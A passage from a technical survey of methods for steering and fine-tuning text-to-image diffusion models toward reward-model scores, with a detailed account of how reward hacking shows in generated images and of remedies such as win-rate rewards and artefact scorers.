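| Best-of-n | the choice among finished images | not needed | n images for each one kept |
| Guidance | each denoising step | usually needed | extra computation at every step |
| Noise optimisation | the starting noise | usually needed | dozens of generations per image |
| ReFL, DRaFT | the generator's weights | needed | memory during training |
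| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | the generator's weights | not needed | many scored images during training |

### Best-of-n

Keeping the highest-scoring of n images moves the output away from the generator's usual output, by an amount that a short calculation gives exactly. Suppose a share u of the generator's images for the prompt score lower than a given image. That image wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected images gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

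$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \text{original}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The two sides are equal when no two images have the same score. For n = 4 the limit is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636, and for n = 16 it is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. Increasing the number of images from 4 to 16 therefore adds only about 1.2 to the divergence.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also never larger than n. If the generator produces an anomalous high-scoring image once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. This limit is the main argument for the method, but it also applies to good images. If only one image in 1,000 gets a difficult prompt right, there is a 1.6% chance that the 16 candidates include a correct one.

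Selecting images by score improves only what the scorer measures. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare their diffusion model, GLIDE, with DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator. In one setting, people preferred GLIDE's match with the caption 80% of the time without CLIP selection, and 69% of the time when CLIP picked the best of DALL-E's outputs. On realism, they preferred GLIDE 84% of the time without CLIP selection and 87% with it. Selecting by CLIP score made DALL-E's images match the caption better but look no more realistic.

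### Guidance during sampling

Guidance changes the image while the generator is still making it. In CLIP guidance, the program computes at each step how the unfinished image would have to change to match the caption better, and shifts the step in that direction:

$$\hat\mu(x_t \mid c) = \mu(x_t \mid c) + s\,\Sigma(x_t \mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, c is the caption, and μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the generator's next step. The functions f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and s sets the strength of the guidance. Ordinary CLIP models are not trained on half-denoised images, so Nichol and colleagues trained one on noisy images.

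They compared it with classifier-free guidance, which uses no scorer at all. The generator predicts the noise ε twice, with the caption and with an empty caption ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

CLIP guidance was clearly better by CLIP score, but human raters disagreed with that ranking. Nichol and colleagues first found the best guidance scale for each method, then collected 1,000 human comparisons on each question and converted them into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

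| Elo rating for | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | −89 | −73 | 83 |
| Match with caption | −106 | 29 | 111 |

These gaps mean people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for the match with the caption. CLIP guidance did improve the match compared with no guidance, but it barely affected realism. Nichol and colleagues suspected it was producing adversarial examples, images with changes that raise CLIP's score without improving the picture. If they were right, the errors carried over from one CLIP model to another, because the model that computed the final scores was different from the one that guided the sampling. A second model of the same family would then be a poor check.

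Classifier-free guidance became standard, but steering by a scorer has returned in other forms. The usual aim is a tilted distribution, in which each image's original probability p is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score r:

$$q(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x, c)/\beta}$$

With β = 1, if one image scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 7.4. Unlike in best-of-n, the number of images drawn does not limit this factor.

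Newer methods also avoid scoring noisy images. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses a flow map, a network trained to jump from any point of the sampling process straight to the end:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1 - t)\,u_{t,1}(x_t)$$

Here time runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), and u is the average direction of travel over the remaining time. The sampler then scores the predicted image x̂₁ and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the current step. These gradients can be erratic. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), one version of the sampler produced gradients so large that the developers had to rescale them.

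Steering is also possible without a gradient. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) generates several samples in parallel, scores them during generation, and replaces low-scoring samples with copies of high-scoring ones. In a test with a diffusion model that generates text, this method beat best-of-n with both four and eight samples.

None of these methods changes the generator's weights, but they can still produce reward hacking. *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a test with a generator that makes pictures of a chosen ImageNet category. For 50 pairs of categories, the researchers set the generator to one category and used HPSv2 to steer it towards a prompt naming the other. Steering worked when the two categories were similar. For example, when the generator was set to "panda" and steered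 towards "lion", an independent classifier gave the images an 81% probability of showing a lion.

When the generator's category was far from the prompt's, the steered images still scored about 0.34 on HPSv2, close to the score when the categories matched. But two classifiers not used in the steering gave the requested category a probability of only about 14%. The images scored −0.71 on ImageReward, compared with +0.30 for matching categories, and their features in DINOv2, another image encoder, resembled those of neither category. Steering with PickScore produced the same pattern. Adding a classifier's judgement to the reward kept more images recognisable but lowered the HPSv2 score, which the researchers present as a trade-off, not a solution. They also warn that all their checks come from models with related pretraining and that they tested only one kind of generator.

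### Optimising the starting noise

A diffusion model's picture depends on the random noise it starts from, so a program can search for noise that leads to a higher score. It generates an image, scores it, and sends the scorer's gradient back through the generator to the noise. Then it adjusts the noise and starts again:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \alpha\,\nabla_z\, r\big(G(z_k, c),\, c\big)$$

Here z is the noise, G the generator with its weights frozen, and α the size of the adjustment. With an ordinary diffusion model, the gradient has to pass through dozens of network calls. *ReNO* (2024) reduces this computation by using generators that need only one step, and it adds a term that keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise. Optimising each image takes 10 to 50 rounds, or 20 to 50 seconds. In some cases, scores on GenEval and a similar benchmark rose by more than 20%. Because GenEval checks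 images with an object detector rather than the optimised scorer, the increase is good evidence of real improvement.

Longer searches and weaker scorers produce worse images. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at every step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was given a prompt for a fly, and DNO optimised the score from the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. The resulting image scored highly but showed no fly. When the reward was darkness, a prompt that included a white cat produced an almost black image with no cat.

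DNO already limits how unusual the noise may become. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is the wrong limit, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, penalises changes in the distribution of images instead:

$$L(z) = -r(x_0, c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(x_0 \mid z, c)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0, c)\,\big]$$

The image is x₀ and the original noise z₀. Nobody can compute this KL term directly, so MIRA estimates it from the model's score function s, the direction in which an image becomes more probable:

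$$\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t \mid z_0, c)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z, c)\|^2\right)$$

This is a rough substitute, since it compares only two totals, and very different pictures can have the same total. Zhai and colleagues therefore also used a distance called CMMD to compare the outputs with 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion images. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time. This rate fell to 56% on the larger generator SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward. People preferred MIRA's images to ReNO's 63% of the time on a one-step version of SDXL.

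The comparison with best-of-n is less favourable to MIRA. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA as much time as best-of-50 needed and had GPT-4o judge the results. When the reward was the aesthetic score, MIRA won 53% of the comparisons on 45 animal prompts, which is no clear difference. It also used 9.0 gigabytes of memory, while best-of-50 used 2.6. When the reward was darkness, MIRA won 80%. The generator rarely produces very dark pictures, so best-of-n has few to choose from. A builder may gain little from optimising the noise if ordinary samples already vary in the desired quality.

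### Sending the scorer's gradient into the weights

Steering and noise optimisation repeat their work for every picture. Fine-tuning does the work once, by changing the generator's weights θ so that its average score rises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over prompts c and starting noise x_T. Since every denoising step is differentiable, backpropagation through the whole chain can in principle compute how each weight affects the score.

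Xu and colleagues introduced a shortcut, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), together with ImageReward. The program starts generating as usual and stops at a random step near the end. From there it predicts the finished picture in one go:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

The formula subtracts the predicted noise ε, weighted by its level σ_t, and rescales the result by the strength α_t of the remaining image. The program scores this prediction and sends the gradient back through that one network call only. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the objective as

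$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(r(\hat{x}_0, c))\big]$$

where φ turns a high reward into a low loss. The first term is the generator's ordinary training loss on real images, which discourages it from forgetting what they look like.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, score the finished picture instead. Their method, DRaFT, sends the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps and the decoder that produces the pixels. To save memory, it trains only small added weight matrices (LoRA), stores only the input of each step, and recomputes the rest as needed.

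Clark and colleagues found that gradients can explode when passed back through the full chain, and that passing them through only the last K steps gave better results for the same number of updates. A gradient that passes through 50 steps is a product of 50 factors, so if each factor enlarges it by 10%, it ends up 117 times too large. Going back a single step gave the most improvement for the computing time used. A refinement, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture, removes it in one step, and sums the gradients from several noised copies. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as the one-step version, for about 10% more computation.

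The truncated gradient carries no information about how the early steps, which determine the composition, affected the score. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes truncation as trading an unbiased gradient for lower memory use.

The main advantage of these methods is speed. On 45 prompts that each named an animal, DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than policy-gradient training. A developer can also scale down the added LoRA matrices after training to make the trained model milder. The main restriction is that the reward must be differentiable. As *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out, this rules out yes-or-no checks such as whether a detector finds three dogs or a text reader finds the right word.

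### Policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods need only the score itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions, in which each decision is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The network predicts a mean and the sampler adds random noise of known size, so a program can calculate how probable each choice was. It can also calculate how to change the weights to make that choice more probable. Their algorithm, DDPO, multiplies this change by the final reward:

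$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

Choices that led to high-scoring images become more likely. The score can come from a detector, a file-size measurement or a model on someone else's server.

Generating images takes a lot of computation, so DDPO can use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the images come from an outdated version of the generator. DDPO corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it limits how much a ratio far from 1 can contribute. Learning is still slow because each image yields only one score. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

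Newer flow models posed a further problem. Their sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so there are no random choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise to each step and correct the direction of travel so that the distribution of images stays the same:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

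Here v is the direction the network predicts, ε is fresh random noise, σ_t sets the strength of the noise, and t runs from 1 (noise) down to 0 (image). Too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and training failed.

Flow-GRPO also changes how the reward enters. It generates a group of G images for the same prompt and compares each reward with the others. The result is the image's advantage:

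$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four images have PickScores of 21, 22, 22 and 23, the mean is 22, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scoring images relative to their group suits preference models, whose scores are clearly meaningful only relative to those of other images for the same prompt. But scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 produce the same advantages. When a group's images are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the scorer's random errors until they affect training as much as real differences in quality would.

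The advantage then takes the place of the reward in the training objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)\right]$$

T is the number of steps, and ρ is the ratio of new to old probability. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ outside a narrow band around 1. The last term is a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving away from its original distribution.

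Liu and colleagues trained with groups of 24 images, using 24 data-centre graphics processors. They made training more than four times faster by generating the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. These images were visibly worse, but comparisons within a group were still informative. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at spelling requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Both rewards were automatic checks of the kind ReFL and DRaFT cannot use. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its relatives since mid-2025. Many try to work out which steps contributed to the reward, because the original method credits all steps equally.

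### Does access to the gradient make hacking easier?

Several papers state that methods using the scorer's gradient are more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that a gradient shows how to change every pixel at once, and the change that raises the score fastest is often a fine pattern that affects the scorer more than a viewer. A policy-gradient method can reinforce only what appears in its random samples, which rarely contain such a pattern. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes this failure in DNO with PickScore as the reward, where the optimiser followed fine-grained noise and the images degraded severely within 30 steps.

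The main experimental support comes from Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts with ImageReward as the reward, using ReFL, DRaFT and their own version of DDPO. They used the aesthetic predictor as a second measure.

| | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
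| Before training | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 hours |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 hours |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 hours |

Human raters ranked the policy-gradient model above DRaFT and DRaFT above ReFL. Zhang and colleagues found that DRaFT and ReFL, the two gradient-based methods, produced overly detailed images with fine-grained noise. They hypothesised that direct access to the gradient was the cause.

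The comparison with ReFL is inconclusive because ReFL raised the reward much more, and its images may have been worse simply because it had optimised more. DRaFT is the better comparison, since it reached nearly the same reward as the policy gradient and people still liked its images less. But Zhang and colleagues also trained their policy-gradient model on ordinary images throughout, which helps keep its output realistic, and DRaFT's basic objective has no such term. The aesthetic scores are not neutral evidence either, because the same predictor had rated all of those ordinary images 6 or higher.

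Some evidence suggests that the gradient itself contributes to reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) leaves the scorer's weights unchanged but takes gradients from a smoothed version that is less sensitive to small changes. This reduced hacking in ReFL, DRaFT and related methods, which is consistent with fragile directions in the gradient being part of the cause.

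Policy-gradient training can also degrade images. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image piece by piece, without using gradients from the scorer. With a version of HPS as the reward, their quality measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps. Distorted objects appeared under every reward they tried, including an object detector.

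The evidence supports a limited claim, that using the reward model's gradients makes hacking faster and adds a kind of fine-grained noise that policy-gradient methods seldom produce. It doesn't show that a policy-gradient model is more trustworthy at the same score. Testing that would require training both kinds of model with the same safeguards, stopping them at the same reward, and having people compare the images. The distinction between the two approaches is also becoming less clear. Euphonium, a method in Liu, He and Li's survey, adds a reward model's gradient to each sampling step during policy-gradient training.

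## How reward hacking shows in generated images

Reward hacking describes a change between two versions of a generator, such as the same model before and after training. Let r be the proxy reward, the score that training raises, and let R be the quality the builder actually wants. For a generator π, each has an average over prompts c and generated images x:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, c)\big], \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, c)\big]$$

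The change from π₀ to π₁ is reward hacking if

$$J_r(\pi_1) > J_r(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi_1) < J_R(\pi_0)$$

Hong and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when one version of a generator scores higher on the reward than another but makes worse images. The two versions can be any two checkpoints. Suppose the average PickScore is 20, 21 and 22 at three successive checkpoints, while people rate the images 5, 7 and 6 out of 10. The final generator is better than the original, but reward hacking occurred between the second and third checkpoints.

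No program can compute R, so researchers estimate it from people's ratings, benchmarks, or held-out scorers (scorers not used in training). They also have to decide what the reward stands for. An object detector, for example, checks only whether the right objects are in the picture. Training on it may make images duller, which is reward hacking if the builder also wanted attractive images but a side effect if the builder wanted only correct objects. Papers often count any decline on another measure as reward hacking.

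The table lists the signs that researchers have described and the rewards they were using at the time.

| Sign | Reward in use | What the reward doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical images | aesthetic predictor | the prompt, variety |
| Photographs turning into drawings | aesthetic predictor | the requested style |
| Oversaturated colour | HPSv2 | natural colour |
| Wrong numbers and positions | HPSv2 | counts and layout, except weakly |
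| Plain scenes around one object | object detector, prompt-matching model | looks, variety |
| Broken anatomy and objects | all of the types above except the aesthetic predictor, which nobody trained on in that study | local structure |
| Writing in place of the thing requested | captions from LLaVA | whether a word or an object produced the caption |
| Higher score without the requested change | CLIP score | whether the change is visible |

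### Near-identical images and changes of style

The first detailed observations date from 2023, when Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the aesthetic predictor's score on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The images improved at first, but with further training the generator produced very similar high-scoring images.

This can happen because the predictor's score, w · u + b, depends on the image embedding u but not on the prompt. If all image embeddings have the same length, the score is highest when u points in the same direction as w, whether the prompt is "cat", "shark" or "bee". The training objective is an average of scores with no term for variety, so a generator that always returned the single highest-scoring image would maximize it. If the scorer takes the prompt into account, the highest-scoring image can differ between prompts, but the objective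 still doesn't reward variety among the images for one prompt.

Black and colleagues used the same predictor and similar prompts with DDPO, and their generator went from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. They point out that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artworks. A reward for large JPEG files, which also ignores the prompt, had a more extreme effect. The generator first added sharp edges and fine noise, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced only noise.

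A change of style may not always come from the scorer. Black and colleagues also trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", with a reward for matching the prompt, and nearly all the images became more like cartoons. They suggest that the vision-language model that judged the images may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that the generator may have learned from its original training data that animals doing human activities usually appear in illustrations. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

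### Oversaturated colour and neglected prompts

Clark and colleagues found that training a generator on HPSv2 made its images more colourful and less photorealistic. A generator they trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score added rich detail even when the prompt called for a simple style. But it almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model did so less than half the time.

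Larger and newer generators have the same problem. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of Apple generators with HPSv2, using a method similar to DRaFT. They stopped training early because HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, using Flow-GRPO with HPSv2 as the reward. The HPSv2 score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When the reward was UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a large vision-language model, the score also rose, but the images became unnaturally dark.

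The table compares FLUX.1-dev before and after training on HPSv2. UniGenBench is Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. T2I-CompBench tests attributes, positions and numbers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| UniGenBench, requested style | 83.9 | 75.2 |
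| GenEval, overall | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.6 | 62.8 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| T2I-CompBench, position in the plane | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| T2I-CompBench, numbers | 61.9 | 56.3 |

Scores from all three held-out scorers rose, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the training had worked. These scorers probably share some of HPSv2's errors, because PickScore and the aesthetic predictor use CLIP, as HPSv2 does, and ImageReward uses the related BLIP. The benchmarks, which check the content of each image, showed the damage.

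The declines also largely match HPSv2's known weaknesses. In Su and colleagues' tests, HPSv2 did no better than chance on position and poorly on one of two counting tests. Training on it did little to reward the generator for keeping those abilities, and most measures of them fell, while texture improved. GenEval's position score doesn't fit this explanation, since it rose from 18.5 to 21.0.

### How tiny score differences drive the training

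Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to the step in Flow-GRPO that compares each image with the others in its group. Suppose four images for one prompt get HPSv2 scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. The mean is 0.2825 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.0011, which gives these advantages:

| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.281 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |
| 0.282 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
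| 0.283 | +0.0005 | +0.45 |
| 0.284 | +0.0015 | +1.34 |

Wang and colleagues call these illusory advantages, because the training treats four almost equal images as if they differed greatly. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, they write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\Delta r_i\big)\right]$$

where G is the number of images in the group, T the number of denoising steps, ρ the ratio of new to old probability and Δr the difference from the group's mean score. In the example, 1/σ multiplies the differences by about 900.

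Now suppose that HPSv2 adds 0.004 to the lowest-scoring image because its colour is unusually vivid. The image's score rises from 0.281 to 0.285, the highest of the four, and its advantage goes from −1.34 to +1.34, so training reinforces the worst image most. The problem probably grows during training, because once the generator has made the easy improvements, its images for a prompt differ less in quality and the scorer's errors decide more of the rankings.

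Wang and colleagues support the normalisation explanation by noting that HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and that training with HPSv2 as the reward failed sooner. This is weak evidence, because the two scorers differ in many other ways. Normalisation also can't be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues found poor images with very high HPSv2 scores when they used a method similar to DRaFT, which doesn't compare images within a group.

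### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the score with the results of direct comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images in the group and chooses the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}\big(x_i \succ x_j\big)$$

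The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the judge chose image i over image j and 0 otherwise. The program then converts the win rates into advantages the same way it converts scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of spread, although Wang and colleagues say that the method works partly because win rates are more spread out than scores. If the judge puts four images in a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again ±0.45 and ±1.34, so the method doesn't reduce them.

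Using win rates instead of raw scores limits the effect of a single extreme score, which reduces the benefit of finding an image that the scorer greatly overrates. In a group of eight, an image whose raw score is far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates and a clear order among the eight, the best image gets 1.53, however large its lead.

The method changes the judge as well as the reward. Wang and colleagues separated the two changes in one experiment by keeping UnifiedReward as the scorer and converting its scores into win rates.

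| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Converting scores to win rates was enough to greatly reduce the drift towards dark images, which supports using win rates to prevent this kind of hacking. But most of the improvement in following prompts came from the pairwise judge, which added 5.1 points on UniGenBench, compared with 0.7 from the conversion. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell by only 1.5 points.

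Comparing every pair of images takes more computation than ordinary scoring. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Builders who have only an ordinary scorer can still convert its scores into win rates with almost no extra computation.

### Broken anatomy and objects

Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

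- HPS, a scorer of the HPSv2 family
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of correct objects and of agreement with the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised those two measures but clearly lowered human-preference scores, aesthetic scores and a measure of technical image quality. PickScore and two broader measures of quality and prompt match did not improve consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more moderate gains.

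The images also differed in ways that matched the reward. Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, and adding the detector didn't prevent this. Optimising for Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on an object, which is consistent with rewarding recognisable objects.

Structural faults appeared under all four rewards. They included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but people judged only one to contain artefacts. A scorer got one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

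| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS's result is within the range that guessing could easily produce with this many pairs, so the test gives no evidence that HPS penalises artefacts. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the faulty image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227. The aesthetic predictor did slightly worse than guessing, but this doesn't show that artefacts raise its score, since the two images in a pair can also differ in colour and composition. Hong and colleagues did not train a generator on the aesthetic predictor or on ImageReward.

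Grounding DINO and ORM fail in another way: they gave the two images the same score in about 70% of the pairs, probably because a chair with five legs is still recognisable as a chair. If a clean image and a faulty one in the same group get equal scores, they also get equal advantages, so training reinforces or discourages both to the same degree.

ImageReward did best among the existing scorers. It has access to separate parts of the image, which may help it detect a local fault, but the test doesn't show whether this or the training data is why it did best.

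### A separate score for artefacts

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the scorer in the last row of the table, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. They left the model's weights unchanged and optimised only the wording of the question, using about 200 generated images that people had labelled as clean or faulty.

The search starts from a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. A program puts the question to the model for each labelled image and collects the wrong answers. A language model analyses the mistakes and writes new versions of the question. The program keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats the process. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and it tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of the answer "no", relative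 to "yes":

$$R_{\text{artefact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the image scores 0.75.

Hong and colleagues then added this score to each training reward. The next table shows realism scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. Higher scores are better.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
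|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. Without it, training on HPS had mixed results. It oversaturated the smaller model's images but still made them more realistic on average, while it lowered the larger model's realism from 0.547 to 0.475. The larger model's images were more realistic to begin with, which may explain the difference.

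The improvement has limits. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic grade for the larger model from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The images' agreement with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the untrained generator's 0.434. This is unsurprising, since ArtifactReward doesn't take the prompt into account.

Human ratings would strengthen the evidence for realism. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o and other AI judges, which mostly agreed, but they may overlook the same faults as the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward. Hong and colleagues also don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so the 80% figure may be too high. Even so, a builder can copy the method easily, because 200 labelled images from the relevant generator are enough to start.

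### Writing in place of the object

Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and it learned to write the requested number in the picture. During training, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each image in words, and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. The reward was higher when the description covered more of the prompt's meaning.

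The generator began to add lettering that resembled the requested number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This was an unplanned typographic attack. Some of the generator's random samples presumably contained letter-like shapes that changed LLaVA's description, and DDPO made such shapes more likely because they received higher rewards.

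The reward in this experiment came from comparing two pieces of text, not from a contrastive scorer, although LLaVA does use a CLIP image encoder. The experiment therefore doesn't show directly that training on CLIP or PickScore leads to unwanted lettering. That is still a reasonable concern, because CLIP often labels an image by a word written in it rather than by the object beside the word. The experiment's generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, could barely spell. Current generators write whole words correctly, which may make the same shortcut easier to find.

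Builders can test whether a generator has learned to raise its reward by adding text to images. They can generate images for prompts that don't request writing, before and after training, and use a text-recognition program to count how many contain legible or half-legible words. The test should include prompts with numbers, because adding text helps the generator most when it can't easily draw what the prompt asks for.

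### A higher score without the requested change

Held-out scorers sometimes reveal a problem. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and monitored the aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in image editing. Their method trains a small network for each edit to raise a score while keeping the picture close to the original. With the strongest weight on ImageReward, further rounds of training barely raised that score, while HPSv2, the CLIP score and the aesthetic score all fell. These results are averages over only three images.

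In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the request was to add sunglasses to a portrait, with the CLIP score as the reward. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, which is very high for a raw CLIP cosine, but no sunglasses appeared. The image had no obvious fault of colour or anatomy.

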